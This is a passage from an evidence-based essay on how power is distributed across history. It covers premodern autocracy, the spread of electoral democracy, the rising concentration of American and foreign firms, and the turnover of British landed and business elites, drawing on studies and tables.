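*The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) complicates the argument about bureaucracy. In its comparison of 31 premodern societies, the source of a ruler's revenue mattered more than population. The researchers scored each case on 27 indicators, such as whether it had a central palace, whether rulers inherited their position, and how easily people could enter the main square. They report how much of the variation in autocracy each factor accounts for on its own.

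| Factor | Variation accounted for | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from mines, trade routes, estates or war | 54% | More autocratic |
| Officials chosen by merit and bound by rules | 53% | Less autocratic |
| Levels of hierarchy | 17% | More autocratic |
| Population | 11% | More autocratic |
| Time since farming began | 5% | No reliable link |

Bureaucracy appears to strengthen autocrats in the cross-cultural sample but to accompany shared rule in Feinman and colleagues' data. Much of this conflict comes from different definitions of bureaucracy. In the earlier data, subordinates count as bureaucrats if the ruler chose them from outside the royal family. Feinman and colleagues asked whether officials earned their posts and followed rules, or served at the ruler's whim. Officials who depend entirely on a ruler add to that ruler's power, but officials bound by rules can limit it.

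The study covers only 40 cases, and some of its indicators are debatable. For example, a rectangular meeting room counts toward autocracy and a round one against it. Still, autocracy in these cases had almost no link with the age of farming, which agrees with the other archaeological evidence that farming alone did not concentrate power.

### Governments that moved both ways

Heldring's review collects evidence against the view, once held by many scholars, that societies progress from bands to tribes, chiefdoms and states. Some peoples of the North American Plains chose to centralize authority for only part of the year. For the communal hunt, they appointed police who could whip offenders and destroy their property. When the hunt ended, the police disbanded and families went their own way.

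To test the idea more widely, Heldring followed 143 early polities from Seshat through 156 successors. The table shows how centralized the successors were.

| Centralization at the start | Low, or no successor | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64.5% | 9.9% | 25.5% |
| Middle | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| High | 38.3% | 11.7% | 50.0% |

A polity in the middle group was more likely to decline or disappear than to become more centralized. Heldring writes that disappearance was about six times as likely as advance, but the ratio in the table is less than two. Half of the highly centralized polities lost that position. He also found no relationship between a polity's territory and its centralization.

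These figures are evidence against the view that every society becomes steadily more centralized, but not against a long-run trend toward large states. Heldring left out the large empires, where a link between size and centralization would be easiest to see. A polity without a successor also counts as a decline, even if a more centralized neighbor conquered it.

Even the first states may not have concentrated much power at the start. Heldring cites work by Robert Allen and colleagues on southern Iraq, where the Tigris and Euphrates sometimes changed course. Farmers who lost their river had to cooperate to bring water from farther away, and they had less for a ruler to seize. States formed where the river had moved away, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they began as a way to rob farmers. Since nobody chose where the rivers went, this is fairly strong causal evidence, though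 only for one region. Tablets from the period also suggest that the early rulers mainly mediated between large kinship groups.

### Two centuries of elections

The evidence for the industrial era comes from election records rather than scattered information on councils. *The rise of electoral democracy* (Herre, Ortiz-Ospina and Rodés-Guirao, 2026) uses the Lexical Index, a dataset that records whether each country has an elected government and parliament, universal suffrage, an opposition, and competitive elections. In the late eighteenth century, two of the 76 countries covered had both an elected government and an elected parliament. By 2025, 165 of 199 did, although many of their elections were not competitive.

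New Zealand was the first country to meet all the conditions for electoral democracy, when women gained the vote there in 1893. The number of electoral democracies reached 20 in the early 1930s and fell to nine by the end of that decade. Democracies became a majority of countries in the 1990s, peaked at 130 in 2015, and numbered 117 in 2025.

A second dataset, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), relies on ratings by thousands of experts and gives a darker picture of the present. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with 74 percent of the world's people living in autocracies, up from 50 percent in 2005. The table compares the two datasets' figures for the number of people living in democracies. The long-run V-Dem figures come from Our World in Data's *200 years ago, everyone lacked democratic rights* (2021) and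 a later update.

| Year | Lexical Index | V-Dem |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Under 1 million | 55 million |
| About 2016 | About 4.4 billion | 3.9 billion |
| 2025 | About 4 billion | 2.2 billion |

The gap in 1900 comes mostly from how the two measures treat women's suffrage. The Lexical Index requires universal suffrage, so only New Zealand qualifies. The V-Dem classification also includes France, Belgium, Australia and Switzerland. It rates Switzerland as a liberal democracy from 1849, although Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. The gap in 2025 comes mostly from India, which has more than 1.4 billion people. V-Dem has classified India as an autocracy since 2017 because of declines in the freedom of its elections, media and civil society.

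As with counts of states, the trend depends on how researchers weight each country. V-Dem's average score for liberal democracy has fallen by 10 percent since 2012 if every country counts equally, and is back at its 1995 level. Weighted by population, it has fallen by 30 percent since 2003 and is back at its 1978 level. Weighted by economic output, it has fallen by more than 36 percent since 2000, to its lowest level in over fifty years.

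Some of this decline may reflect experts becoming more pessimistic. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argue that more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, show little global backsliding. Herre and colleagues report that 111 of 199 countries had changed governments through an election in the previous 12 years, and that this number continued to rise slowly over the last two decades. But a ruler can weaken courts and newspapers for years before losing or canceling an election, so indicators based on elections may show backsliding late.

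Voting rights are also an incomplete guide to the number of centers of power. A parliament or court that can block the executive may be one, but an individual voter is not. In the United States, the president gained power at the expense of Congress in 2025, while the number of voters hardly changed. V-Dem's score for the legislature's constraints on the president fell by a third that year, to its lowest level in over 100 years, while its scores for elections stayed stable.

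### Income, labor and land

Elections spread in the same two centuries as industry, and scholars have several theories of why industry might have caused this. In the GovAI talk transcript *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, the political scientist Carles Boix emphasizes the skills that machines require of workers. The textile mills of nineteenth-century Manchester used unskilled labor. Wages were low, inequality was high, and the rich had reason to keep poor people from voting. The assembly lines of Detroit needed semi-skilled workers, whose wages rose. As inequality fell, elites had less to fear from the poor majority, and democracy became stable. Computers then replaced many routine jobs, and inequality rose again.

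The dates fit Boix's theory loosely. Inequality in Britain, the United States and Japan was high in the nineteenth century, fell in the first half of the twentieth, and has grown since about 1970 or 1980. But Mexico and Venezuela widened male suffrage in the mid-1800s, when they had hardly any industry, New Zealand was mainly a farming country in 1893, and India was poor and agricultural when it became a democracy in 1950. In his talk, Boix does not estimate how much the change in production methods contributed.

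The effect of income on democracy is easier to test. Rich countries are more often democratic, but this could be because something in their earlier history made them both rich and democratic. In *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Yared (2008) found that among countries with the same earlier democracy score, an income 2.7 times as high went with a score about 0.07 higher five years later, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they controlled for each country's fixed characteristics by comparing it with itself over time, the estimate fell to 0.01, which they could not distinguish from zero. Boix later extended the data back to the early nineteenth century and found a positive effect, so the question remains open.

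Income may do more to preserve democracy than to create it. In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. V-Dem's data now include exceptions, such as Turkey.

*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries. This supports the view that elites extended the vote out of fear, because a foreign revolution is less likely than a local strike to share a cause with local reform. Unions could make the threat of revolution more credible, but the study does not measure their separate effect.

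Industry could also have helped by making landowners less important. Landlords cannot move their land abroad, so they have more to lose from voters who want to tax or divide it. Ziblatt (2008) examined a 1912 vote on electoral reform in the Prussian parliament in *Does Landholding Inequality Block Democratization?* Members from districts where a few families owned most of the land were more likely to oppose reform. This is only a correlation within one parliament, but it shows resistance to wider suffrage in a country that was already highly industrial.

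Industrial dictatorships are the main problem for all these theories. Germany had large factories and strong unions when Hitler took power in 1933. The Soviet Union industrialized under Stalin, and China became the world's largest manufacturer under one-party rule. South Korea and Taiwan also industrialized under dictators but later became democracies. Industry may have made democracy more likely on average, but it did not guarantee it.

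### Votes for soldiers

Stasavage found that councils were about twice as common in societies that gave warriors great prestige as in those that gave them none. Rulers who need many soldiers may have to offer them a say in government, as Athens did with the poor citizens who rowed its warships. In nineteenth-century Europe, supporters of wider voting rights spoke of "one man, one gun, one vote".

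In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected data on the armed forces of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century by letting governments move and supply far more men. In the late twentieth century, accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful. The French Revolution made little lasting difference to the proportion of people under arms, although many historians treat it as the turning point.

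If soldiers could bargain for the vote, railways helped disperse power inside states while helping some states conquer others. But the study measures how technology affected the size of armies, and the link from armies to voting rights rests mainly on timing, since many European countries extended the vote around the end of the First World War. However, New Zealand gave women the vote in peacetime, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which could force people to fight without bargaining with them, raised enormous armies without free elections.

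Armies also shrank in many countries during the decades when democracy spread fastest, so democracy does not quickly disappear when governments need fewer soldiers, though it may still be less secure in the long run. The researcher Ben Garfinkel bases a pessimistic forecast for democracy partly on the idea that industrial conditions made ordinary people hard to ignore.

### Protest and surveillance

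Studies of digital technology give better evidence of causation, because networks reached some places earlier than others for reasons that had little to do with politics. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, studied the Russian protests of December 2011. VK, the country's largest social network, spread first among people who had studied at the same university as its founder, so their home cities tended to adopt it early. The economists used this difference in timing to estimate that 10 percent more VK users led to 19 percent more protesters. VK did not make people more critical of the government, which suggests that it mainly helped existing critics organize.

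Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, reached a similar conclusion about mobile phones in Africa. They compared areas with more and less lightning, because frequent lightning damages equipment and slows the spread of coverage. Phones increased protest during economic downturns but not in good times. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, found that mobile internet lowered people's approval of their governments, but only where the government did not censor the internet.

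But protests often fail. The Russian government survived the 2011 demonstrations and later tightened its control over VK. None of these studies shows that digital technology made a country more democratic.

Governments can use the same technology to watch their opponents. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that unrest was lower afterward where they had bought more. Good weather makes protests more likely, but this effect was weaker in places with more of the technology. This is reasonably good evidence that the technology suppressed protest and was not just present in places that were becoming calmer anyway.

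Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied the spread of an earlier Chinese surveillance program from county to county. Local governments with more digital surveillance arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a ruler who can't tell opponents from everyone else has to win wide support with schools, clinics and welfare, while one who can identify them may find it easier to arrest them. As with the surveyors and the village council, better information lets a ruler govern with less consent.

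The Chinese studies concern a state that was already autocratic, so they are evidence that digital technology can strengthen autocracy, but not that it can end democracy. The timing of the worldwide decline in democracy since the early 2000s is weak evidence that smartphones and social media caused it. The decline coincided with their spread, but V-Dem's population-weighted score peaked in 2003, before either was common, and democracy was still gaining in the 1990s as the internet spread widely. Of the 44 countries that Nord and colleagues now classify as becoming more autocratic, 32 have increased media censorship, a tactic governments used long before the internet.

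## Data on the concentration of firms

The number of states has grown since 1945, but large firms have taken a growing share of business. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) found that the largest 1 percent of American corporations owned 70 percent of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. The share of the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent.

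The figures come from the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, which has published tables of corporations by size since 1918. The tables give the number of corporations in each size class and their combined assets, sales or income, but no data on individual firms. Kwon and colleagues fitted a curve through the classes to estimate how much the top 1 percent of corporations held. Other estimation methods gave almost the same results.

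Concentration is highest when measured by assets. The top 1 percent of corporations by sales made 60 percent of all corporate sales in 1959 and 80 percent in 2018. The top 1 percent by net income earned 60 percent of all corporate net income in 1918 and 79 percent in 1974.

### What the top 1 percent contains

The number of firms in a percentage group rises with the total number of firms. The United States had 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 0.1 percent grew from about 460 firms to about 5,800. If a million tiny companies register, the top group includes more firms and its share rises, even if no large firm has grown.

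Kwon and colleagues therefore also calculated the top 1 percent's share of what the top 10 percent held. If the sizes of large firms follow a Pareto distribution, this ratio is

R = (0.01/0.10)^(1 − 1/k)

where a lower k means that the very largest firms are further ahead of the rest. R is 0.68 if k is 1.2 and 0.90 if k is 1.05. The total number of firms does not appear in the formula, so new tiny companies can't change the ratio. It rose in much the same way as the simple share did.

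The share of assets held by a fixed number of firms is closer to a count of centers of power. The 100 largest manufacturers owned around 20 percent of manufacturing assets in 1909 and over 50 percent by the 1970s. Those shares imply that the effective number of manufacturers was at most 2,500 in 1909 and 400 in the 1970s. But the total number of manufacturing corporations rose from 92,000 in 1930 to 198,000 in 1970.

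### Factories first, shops later

The table shows the percentage of assets that the top 1 percent of corporations held in several parts of the economy, averaged over each decade.

| Sector | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | 74 | 85 | 93 | 97 |
| Manufacturing | 67 | 70 | 85 | 91 | 95 |
| Mining | 54 | 59 | 78 | 89 | 93 |
| Services | 46 | 46 | 57 | 80 | 87 |
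| Retail and wholesale | 49 | 44 | 54 | 74 | 86 |
| Agriculture | 33 | 36 | 31 | 41 | 47 |

Manufacturing and mining became more concentrated mainly before the 1970s, and services and trade mainly afterward. This roughly matches the order in which mass production and then computers spread.

Whether concentration sped up depends on the measure. The share of all assets held by the top 1 percent of firms rose by 13 percentage points between the 1930s and the 1970s and by 12 points between the 1970s and the 2010s, so concentration did not speed up by this measure. But the share held by the other 99 percent fell by 46 percent in the first period, from 28 to 15 percent of assets, and by 80 percent in the second, from 15 to 3 percent. The data on firms therefore provide some support for the escalation claim if we measure proportional falls. They cannot show whether electricity concentrated business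 more than steam did, because no reliable figures for the whole economy exist before 1918.

The economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux disputes the early part of this record. In *The Problem of Bigness* (2019), she saw no clear trend in concentration during the first half of the twentieth century, either in manufacturing or in the whole economy. The tax data are consistent with this for the 1930s to the 1950s, when the overall share rose by only two points. The disagreement seems to be about manufacturing before 1930, where the estimates come from scattered lists of the largest firms.

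Kwon and colleagues also report some evidence of smaller changes. Trends tend to be weaker in studies of only the twenty or so largest firms than in studies of broader groups. In narrowly defined manufacturing industries, the average share of the top four firms hardly changed between 1963 and 1982. So the growth of large firms did not always mean that a few of them came to dominate, or that each industry had fewer leaders.

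### Sales and jobs in other countries

The newest data, from *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026), cover ten economies besides the United States. In the six countries with long records of sales, including Germany, France and the United States, the top 1 percent of firms typically made around 50 percent of sales in the 1950s and 80 percent by the 2010s. In countries that industrialized early, such as Britain and Germany, large manufacturers grew most in the early twentieth century.

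South Korea, which industrialized later, went through the same change later. In an earlier draft, Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2024) report that the share of its 100 largest manufacturers rose from about 20 percent in the early 1970s to 45 percent in the early 2010s. Australia's top shares, however, have been fairly flat since 2000. The researchers chose market economies with good records, so the results don't cover China or the Soviet Union, where the state owned or directed many of the largest enterprises.

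The top 1 percent of firms by number of employees, by contrast, had about half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century. NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* identifies retail and wholesale trade as the main exception, because employment there became concentrated about as much as sales did. Ma and colleagues suggest that large manufacturers expanded by buying machines instead of hiring people, while shops could automate less. If so, the largest firms gained much more control over production than over employment.

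### Paying once to produce cheaply

Technology could favor large firms if it costs a lot to set up but then makes each unit cheaper. Suppose a bakery can make a loaf by hand for $3, or spend $1 million on a plant that makes loaves for $2 each. The plant pays for itself only after a million loaves, so a national bakery will build it but a village bakery won't. The village bakery may survive because some people prefer its bread, but the national one will take a larger share of the market.

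In an earlier version of their paper, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022) tested this idea with the share of each industry's investment that went to research and development and to information technology. Such spending mostly comes before any sales. In simplified form, their main comparison is

change in top 1% share = year effect + b × change in R&D and IT share + error

with both changes measured over periods such as twenty years and the year effect removing trends common to all industries. They found a positive b, so concentration rose most in the industries where this kind of investment grew most. Those industries also increased their output faster, which would be surprising if large firms had mainly been restricting supply to raise prices.

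The dates fit in several industries. Concentration in restaurants began to rise in the 1960s, when the big chains appeared, and in retail around 1970, as discount stores spread. But people were also traveling and eating out more, which may have made chains profitable before they bought computers. Large firms might also spend more on research because they are already large. To address this, the researchers also measured new technology by breakthrough patents and found that concentration rose with those too. That makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule out a common cause. The published article leaves this analysis out and says only that a good explanation must account for the whole century and the different timing across industries.

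Two rival explanations, foreign trade and antitrust enforcement, fit the data less well. Foreign trade began to grow rapidly only around the 1970s, after most of the rise in manufacturing concentration. The researchers also found no significant relationship between overall concentration and either the number of federal antitrust cases or the budget of the government's antitrust lawyers.

### The merger wave of 1895–1904

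The most sudden concentration of American business came from mergers. According to the *Introduction* to Lamoreaux's book on these mergers, firms formed four consolidations in 1895, sixteen in 1898 and sixty-three in 1899, but only three in 1904. Many or all of the competitors in an industry joined at once, whereas later merger waves usually involved a large firm buying smaller ones. About 1,800 firms disappeared into nearly 160 combinations. By Lamoreaux's cautious estimate, about a third of the new companies started with more than 70 percent of their market.

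Mass production helped cause the wave by making price wars worse. A nail factory might spend $1 on steel and wages for each keg of nails and owe another $1 per keg for its buildings and machines. If the price falls to $1.50 in a slump, the factory loses 50 cents on each keg if it keeps working but $1 if it stops. So it and its rivals keep working, and each has reason to cut prices further to win customers.

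*Quantitative and qualitative evidence on the great merger movement*, a chapter of the same book, argues that this happened mainly in industries that had expanded quickly just before the financial panic of 1893. Firms in these industries were new and closely matched, with high fixed costs and no loyal customers yet. Makers of wire nails fit this description and merged. Makers of steel rails also used mass production but did not consolidate, so the technology alone cannot explain the merger wave.

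The law also mattered. In 1888, New Jersey passed a law that let corporations hold stock in other companies, which most states prohibited. Freyer (1995), in *Legal Restraints on Economic Coordination*, reports that the business historians Alfred Chandler and Leslie Hannah argued that different cartel policies help explain why the British and American merger waves differed in scale. Competitors who cannot legally agree on a price have an extra reason to merge. Ahumada (2026) examines the high tariffs of the time as another possible cause, and cites an estimate that the merging firms had up to half of American manufacturing capacity.

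Most of the new giant firms did not keep their market positions. *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904* (Lamoreaux 1988) found that most were less efficient than the rivals that soon appeared. When they raised prices, new firms entered and took their customers. One study of the earnings of 136 powerful mergers between 1901 and 1932 rated 37 percent as complete failures and 44 percent as successes.

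Firms that survived this shakeout lasted much longer. Two thirds of the 100 largest firms of 1903 went out of business or shrank within about two decades. More than 90 percent of the 100 largest firms of 1919 had at least as much in real assets half a century later. By 1919, the leading firms had learned to protect themselves with brands, research laboratories and patents. Mergers quickly produced a first set of giant firms, but lasting concentration depended more on how firms competed afterward.

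Meatpacking shows how technology could concentrate an industry without a merger. In the 1870s, railroads carried live cattle to eastern cities, where local butchers slaughtered them. Gustavus Swift had an engineer design a refrigerated railroad car, bought rights to ice on the Great Lakes, and built ice stations along the route. He could then slaughter cattle in the Midwest and ship only the meat. Only firms rich enough to build similar systems could compete, and by 1887 four companies supplied about 85 percent of the refrigerated beef shipped across state lines. Beef became cheaper, and many local butchers lost business. The packers then used their position to fix prices, so efficiency does not fully explain their later dominance.

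### Superstar firms

The best-known explanation of concentration in the digital era is that the most productive firms have gained market share. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, call these "superstar firms" and use them to explain why workers receive a smaller share of national income. Suppose a superstar pays 50 percent of its income to workers and every other firm pays 70 percent. If the superstar's share of the economy grows from 20 to 50 percent, the workers' overall share falls from 66 to 60 percent, even though no firm has changed the share it pays them.

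Using data on individual firms from the US Economic Census since 1982, Autor and colleagues found, as they expected, that sales became more concentrated and that the workers' share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. Most of the fall came from business shifting between firms rather than from the typical firm paying out a smaller share. They found similar trends abroad. In a passage quoted in The Business Standard's *What if companies get big because they're better?*, they point out that concentration appears to have risen in the European Union even though antitrust enforcement there had, if anything, become stricter.

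This is good evidence that weak American antitrust enforcement was not the main cause. The evidence that superstar firms are new is weaker. In the tax data, concentration was also rising before 1980, but the workers' share did not fall in most industries during those decades. Either the earlier rise worked differently, or something else was keeping wages up.

Information technology may have helped leading firms. According to Kwon and colleagues, the economist James Bessen found that industries that used it more intensively were more concentrated between 1997 and 2012. Proprietary software is a plausible reason. A small shop can buy the same cash register as a chain, but not the software the chain wrote to manage its stock. One of Hanson's readers made a similar point about software on private servers. This advantage may not last, however, because skilled employees can change jobs and other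 companies can sell similar programs.

### Fewer owners, as many cafés

National concentration can rise without leaving customers fewer firms to choose from. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2019) explain that most markets are local, so a coffee shop in Manhattan does not compete with one in Seattle.

If 100 towns each have four independent cafés with equal sales, there are 400 firms, and the top 1 percent, four firms, make 1 percent of all sales. Now two chains each open a café in every town, and two of the independents in each town close. If all cafés still have equal sales, every town still has four competing cafés. But there are now only 202 firms, and the top 1 percent, the two chains, make 50 percent of all sales.

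| | Before the chains | After the chains |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the country | 400 | 202 |
| Share of the top 1 percent | 1% | 50% |
| Effective number of firms in the country | 400 | 7.9 |
| Competing cafés in each town | 4 | 4 |

If all the independents had stayed open, each town would have six cafés, and the share of the top 1 percent would still have risen to about a third. National concentration can therefore increase while local concentration falls.

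Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2018), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, found that national concentration rose while local concentration fell in many American industries between 1990 and 2014. They also found that when one of an industry's top firms opened a new location, local concentration fell and stayed lower for at least seven years. When they left out the top firm in the industries where the trends diverged, both the national rise and the local fall were smaller, so large firms were helping to cause both.

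This matters a great deal for prices but less for the distribution of power. In the example, customers have as much choice as before, but two head offices now set wages, menus and opening hours in half of the country's cafés. A count of centers of power should therefore give more weight to the national figure than to the local one. The data end in 2014, and the town is a less useful unit for goods that people buy online.

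### When a government can overrule a firm

Size is a poor guide to whether a firm is a center of power. Ma and colleagues cite a fairly small rental company with a near-monopoly in Chicago's Hyde Park neighborhood that probably has more market power there than most Starbucks or Walmart stores have. In the American tax data, profits as a percentage of sales show no long-run trend, although concentration rose for most of the century. This suggests that size alone did not let large firms charge whatever they liked, though it does not settle how much market power they have.

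Standard Oil came closer than most firms to being a center of power. Its share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4 to 90 percent during the 1870s. Lamoreaux argues that its refineries had no great initial advantage and attributes its growth mainly to secret railroad discounts that rival refiners could not get. When Ohio's attorney general sued to dissolve the company, a powerful party boss warned him that the case would hurt his career. The attorney general won in 1892, but Standard moved its legal home to New Jersey and kept its monopoly. The Supreme Court did not break it up until 1911, although Congress had passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890.

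Dividing power inside a country can make a large firm harder to control. Ohio could not readily overrule Standard Oil because authority was divided among the states, and another state wanted Standard Oil's business. The federal government was eventually able to overrule the company.

The government's later antitrust cases had mixed results. The Supreme Court broke up American Tobacco in 1911 as well, but the cases against US Steel and International Harvester failed. In 1912, a jury acquitted directors of the meatpackers' jointly owned company, but the owners dissolved it to avoid further trouble. Between 1938 and 1975, antitrust cases led to 136 orders that made firms license their patents, and a third of these orders required them to do so for free. Since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly asked whether a firm has harmed consumers, which makes such interventions harder to justify.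 In the Microsoft case, a trial court ordered a break-up, an appeals court overturned the order, and the company settled.

These cases restrained particular firms without reversing the overall trend. They could also affect which firms became dominant next. Microsoft's browser fell into obscurity after the settlement. Google launched Chrome in 2008, and ten years later it had 63 percent of the world browser market. Lamoreaux wonders whether Chrome would have succeeded if the government had not first restrained Microsoft.

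Firms can also influence the governments that are supposed to restrain them. Standard Oil gave $250,000 to help defeat a presidential candidate in 1896, and in 1907 Congress banned corporations from contributing to national campaigns. Google spent less than $50,000 lobbying the federal government in 2002 and more than $18 million in 2017. Such spending is also a sign that firms depend on the government, since a company that could ignore it would not need to persuade it. Even the largest firms rely on states for charters, patents and contracts, and for the courts that enforce them.

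An international firm has to satisfy several governments. In 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission dropped its investigation into whether Google's search results unfairly favored the company's own services. The European Commission pursued a similar complaint and fined Google $2.7 billion in 2017.

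## Wealth and family records of elite turnover

A new technology can change who holds power without changing how many people share it. Suppose ten families own half of a country's wealth, all of it in land. If factories become more valuable than land, ten other families might end up with half of the wealth. Turnover would be complete, but wealth would be as concentrated as before. The ten landowning families might instead buy the factories and end up with four fifths of the wealth, in which case wealth would be more concentrated but the same families would hold it.

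To measure elite turnover, the rate at which other people or families replace those at the top, researchers have to follow people or families over time. Prehistoric house sizes and the market shares of large firms show only how much the top group holds.

### Landowners and businessmen in Britain

When a rich person dies in Britain, the executors usually have to prove the will in court, which creates a probate record of the estate's value. The historian William Rubinstein searched these records for the largest fortunes since 1809. He estimated landed wealth separately, because the records left out land for most of the nineteenth century. *Families, firms and the rich* (2011), a post on a historian's blog, reproduces his counts of people who died worth at least £1 million. The table adds the rate per decade.

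| Years of death | Landed millionaires | Per decade | Other millionaires | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1809–1858 | 75 | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| 1858–1879 | 33 | 15 | 30 | 14 |
| 1880–1899 | 32 | 16 | 59 | 30 |
| 1900–1914 | – | – | 75 | 50 |

The post concludes that the number of landed millionaires fell considerably after the middle of the century, but its first period is more than twice as long as the next two. The number per decade hardly changed. Businessmen overtook landowners around 1880 because the number of rich businessmen rose greatly.

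The richest landowners kept their lead for longer. *The anatomy of Britain's inter-war super-rich* (Scott, 2021) reports Rubinstein's view that they were richer than the richest businessmen until at least 1914. Scott used tax records of living people, which show fortunes nearer their peak than wills do. By 1928 the shipping magnate Sir John Ellerman, whose father had left £600, had an income of £1,553,000. The Dukes of Bedford and Westminster ranked seventh and eighth, with £360,000 and £336,000. A few years later, land was the main source of income for only 8 percent of people with more than £50,000 a year.

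Few of the first new fortunes came from factories. *Who Were the Rich*, in the London Review of Books, describes Rubinstein's directory of 881 people who died between 1809 and 1839 leaving at least £100,000, not counting land. Very few of them had large industrial fortunes, and two thirds of the wealth was in London. Rubinstein found in *Men of Property* that the largest group of rich Victorians made their money in commerce and finance. Textiles, the leading industry of the industrial revolution, produced only about a tenth of the millionaires whose wealth was not in land.

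London's merchants and bankers were already rich before steam power, so part of the apparent turnover was one old elite's wealth growing faster than another's. In *Unequal English Wealth since 1670*, Lindert (1986) found that both titled landowners and merchants accumulated personal wealth much faster than the rest of society between 1740 and 1873, a period that covers most of the steam age.

Titles give a misleading picture of how far businessmen merged with the landed aristocracy. According to Rubinstein's chapter *The Evolution of the British Aristocracy in the Twentieth Century*, the Crown created 400 to 500 peerages in the century before 1880. Apart from those for senior judges, no more than about 20 went to people who had made money in business or the professions. Between 1880 and 1945, businessmen received nearly half of the new peerages, but few of them became great landowners. *Businessmen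 and land ownership in the late nineteenth century* (Nicholas, 1999) examines 295 businessmen and finds that only a small group owned land on a large scale, and that even they kept little of their wealth in it. A count of peers would suggest that the aristocracy survived, although many of its members were new.

### When the aristocracy lost its money

Many historians date the decline of the landed families from the 1870s, when railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Britain and farm prices collapsed. If they are right, steam technology helped bring down the old elite. The London Review of Books' *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* notes that the aristocracy once owned about 75 percent of the land in England and Wales, and that only a handful of old landed millionaires remain.

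Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, dispute when the aristocracy's wealth began to decline. They collected the probate records of 3,074 hereditary peers and found no fall in peers' wealth during the farming depression, although farmland lost almost two thirds of its value. Wealth began to fall among peers who inherited their titles in the early 1920s, just after the government raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 20 to 40 percent. From then on, peers lost wealth at roughly the same pace as other rich people.

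This points to war and taxation more than to technology. Rubinstein (2004), in *Loaded, landed and out of luck*, also thinks the tax authorities largely decided the fate of the rich in the twentieth century. Cummins (2021), in *Where Is the Middle Class*, used 18 million English probates and found that the richest 1 percent's share of wealth fell from 73 percent in the 1890s to about 20 percent. Most of what they lost went to the rest of the top 20 to 30 percent, and the majority of people still die with nothing.

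But Bond and Morton's data leave out land held in family settlements, which restricted an heir's right to sell it. Most great estates were held this way, so the data would barely reflect a fall in land prices. The averages also include new peers. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier article from the same project, found that rich businessmen with new peerages masked a decline between the wars. The old families' wealth may therefore have started to fall earlier than the averages suggest.

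Rich Britons may also have kept more wealth than the records show, because they increasingly used trusts and gifts to avoid tax. Cummins estimates that hidden wealth accounts for 20 to 32 percent of the recorded decline among the richest Britons. Even in the official figures, peers' wealth later partly recovered. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that peers left an average of more than £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War, and nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008.

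### Rulers who feared railways

British landowners controlled Parliament when industry began to grow, and could have tried to stop it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that the landowners did not because they expected to stay in power. In what they call the political replacement effect, a ruler may block a new technology that would bring in revenue if it also makes losing power more likely. Those who gain from the technology could promise to compensate the ruler, but a ruler who has lost power cannot make them keep the promise.

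Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year and a new technology would raise this to 130. For a very secure ruler, the technology might lower the chance of staying in power from 98 to 95 percent. Expected revenue still rises from 98 to 123.5, so the ruler allows it. For a less secure ruler, the chance might fall from 90 to 60 percent, which lowers expected revenue from 90 to 78, so this ruler blocks it. A ruler with strong rivals might have a 40 percent chance of staying in power without the technology and 50 percent with it, because the public will punish a failure to modernize. Expected revenue rises from 40 to 65, so this ruler also allows it. Rulers are therefore most likely to block technology when they have few competitors but still fear losing power.

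Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to five countries. The House of Lords protected Britain's landowners, who extended the vote gradually. Prussia's landed nobles, the Junkers, opposed industry in the east and distrusted railways until the 1850s, when an alliance with industrialists secured their position. Austria-Hungary's government thought railways would spread revolution. Russian officials feared that factories would gather discontented workers in cities and that railways would let them travel. Japan's rulers restricted foreign trade until an American fleet arrived in 1853, then industrialized to avoid conquest.

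Russia also changed course because of a foreign threat. After losing the Crimean War in 1856, it built more railways and freed the serfs. Industry then brought the unrest that the government had feared, including the revolution of 1905. Russia had already built several railway lines under Nicholas I, who ruled from 1825 to 1855, including the one from St. Petersburg to Moscow, although Acemoglu and Robinson repeat a claim that it built only one. But it had very little track for so large a country, and in 1860 its industrial output per person was an eighth of Britain's.

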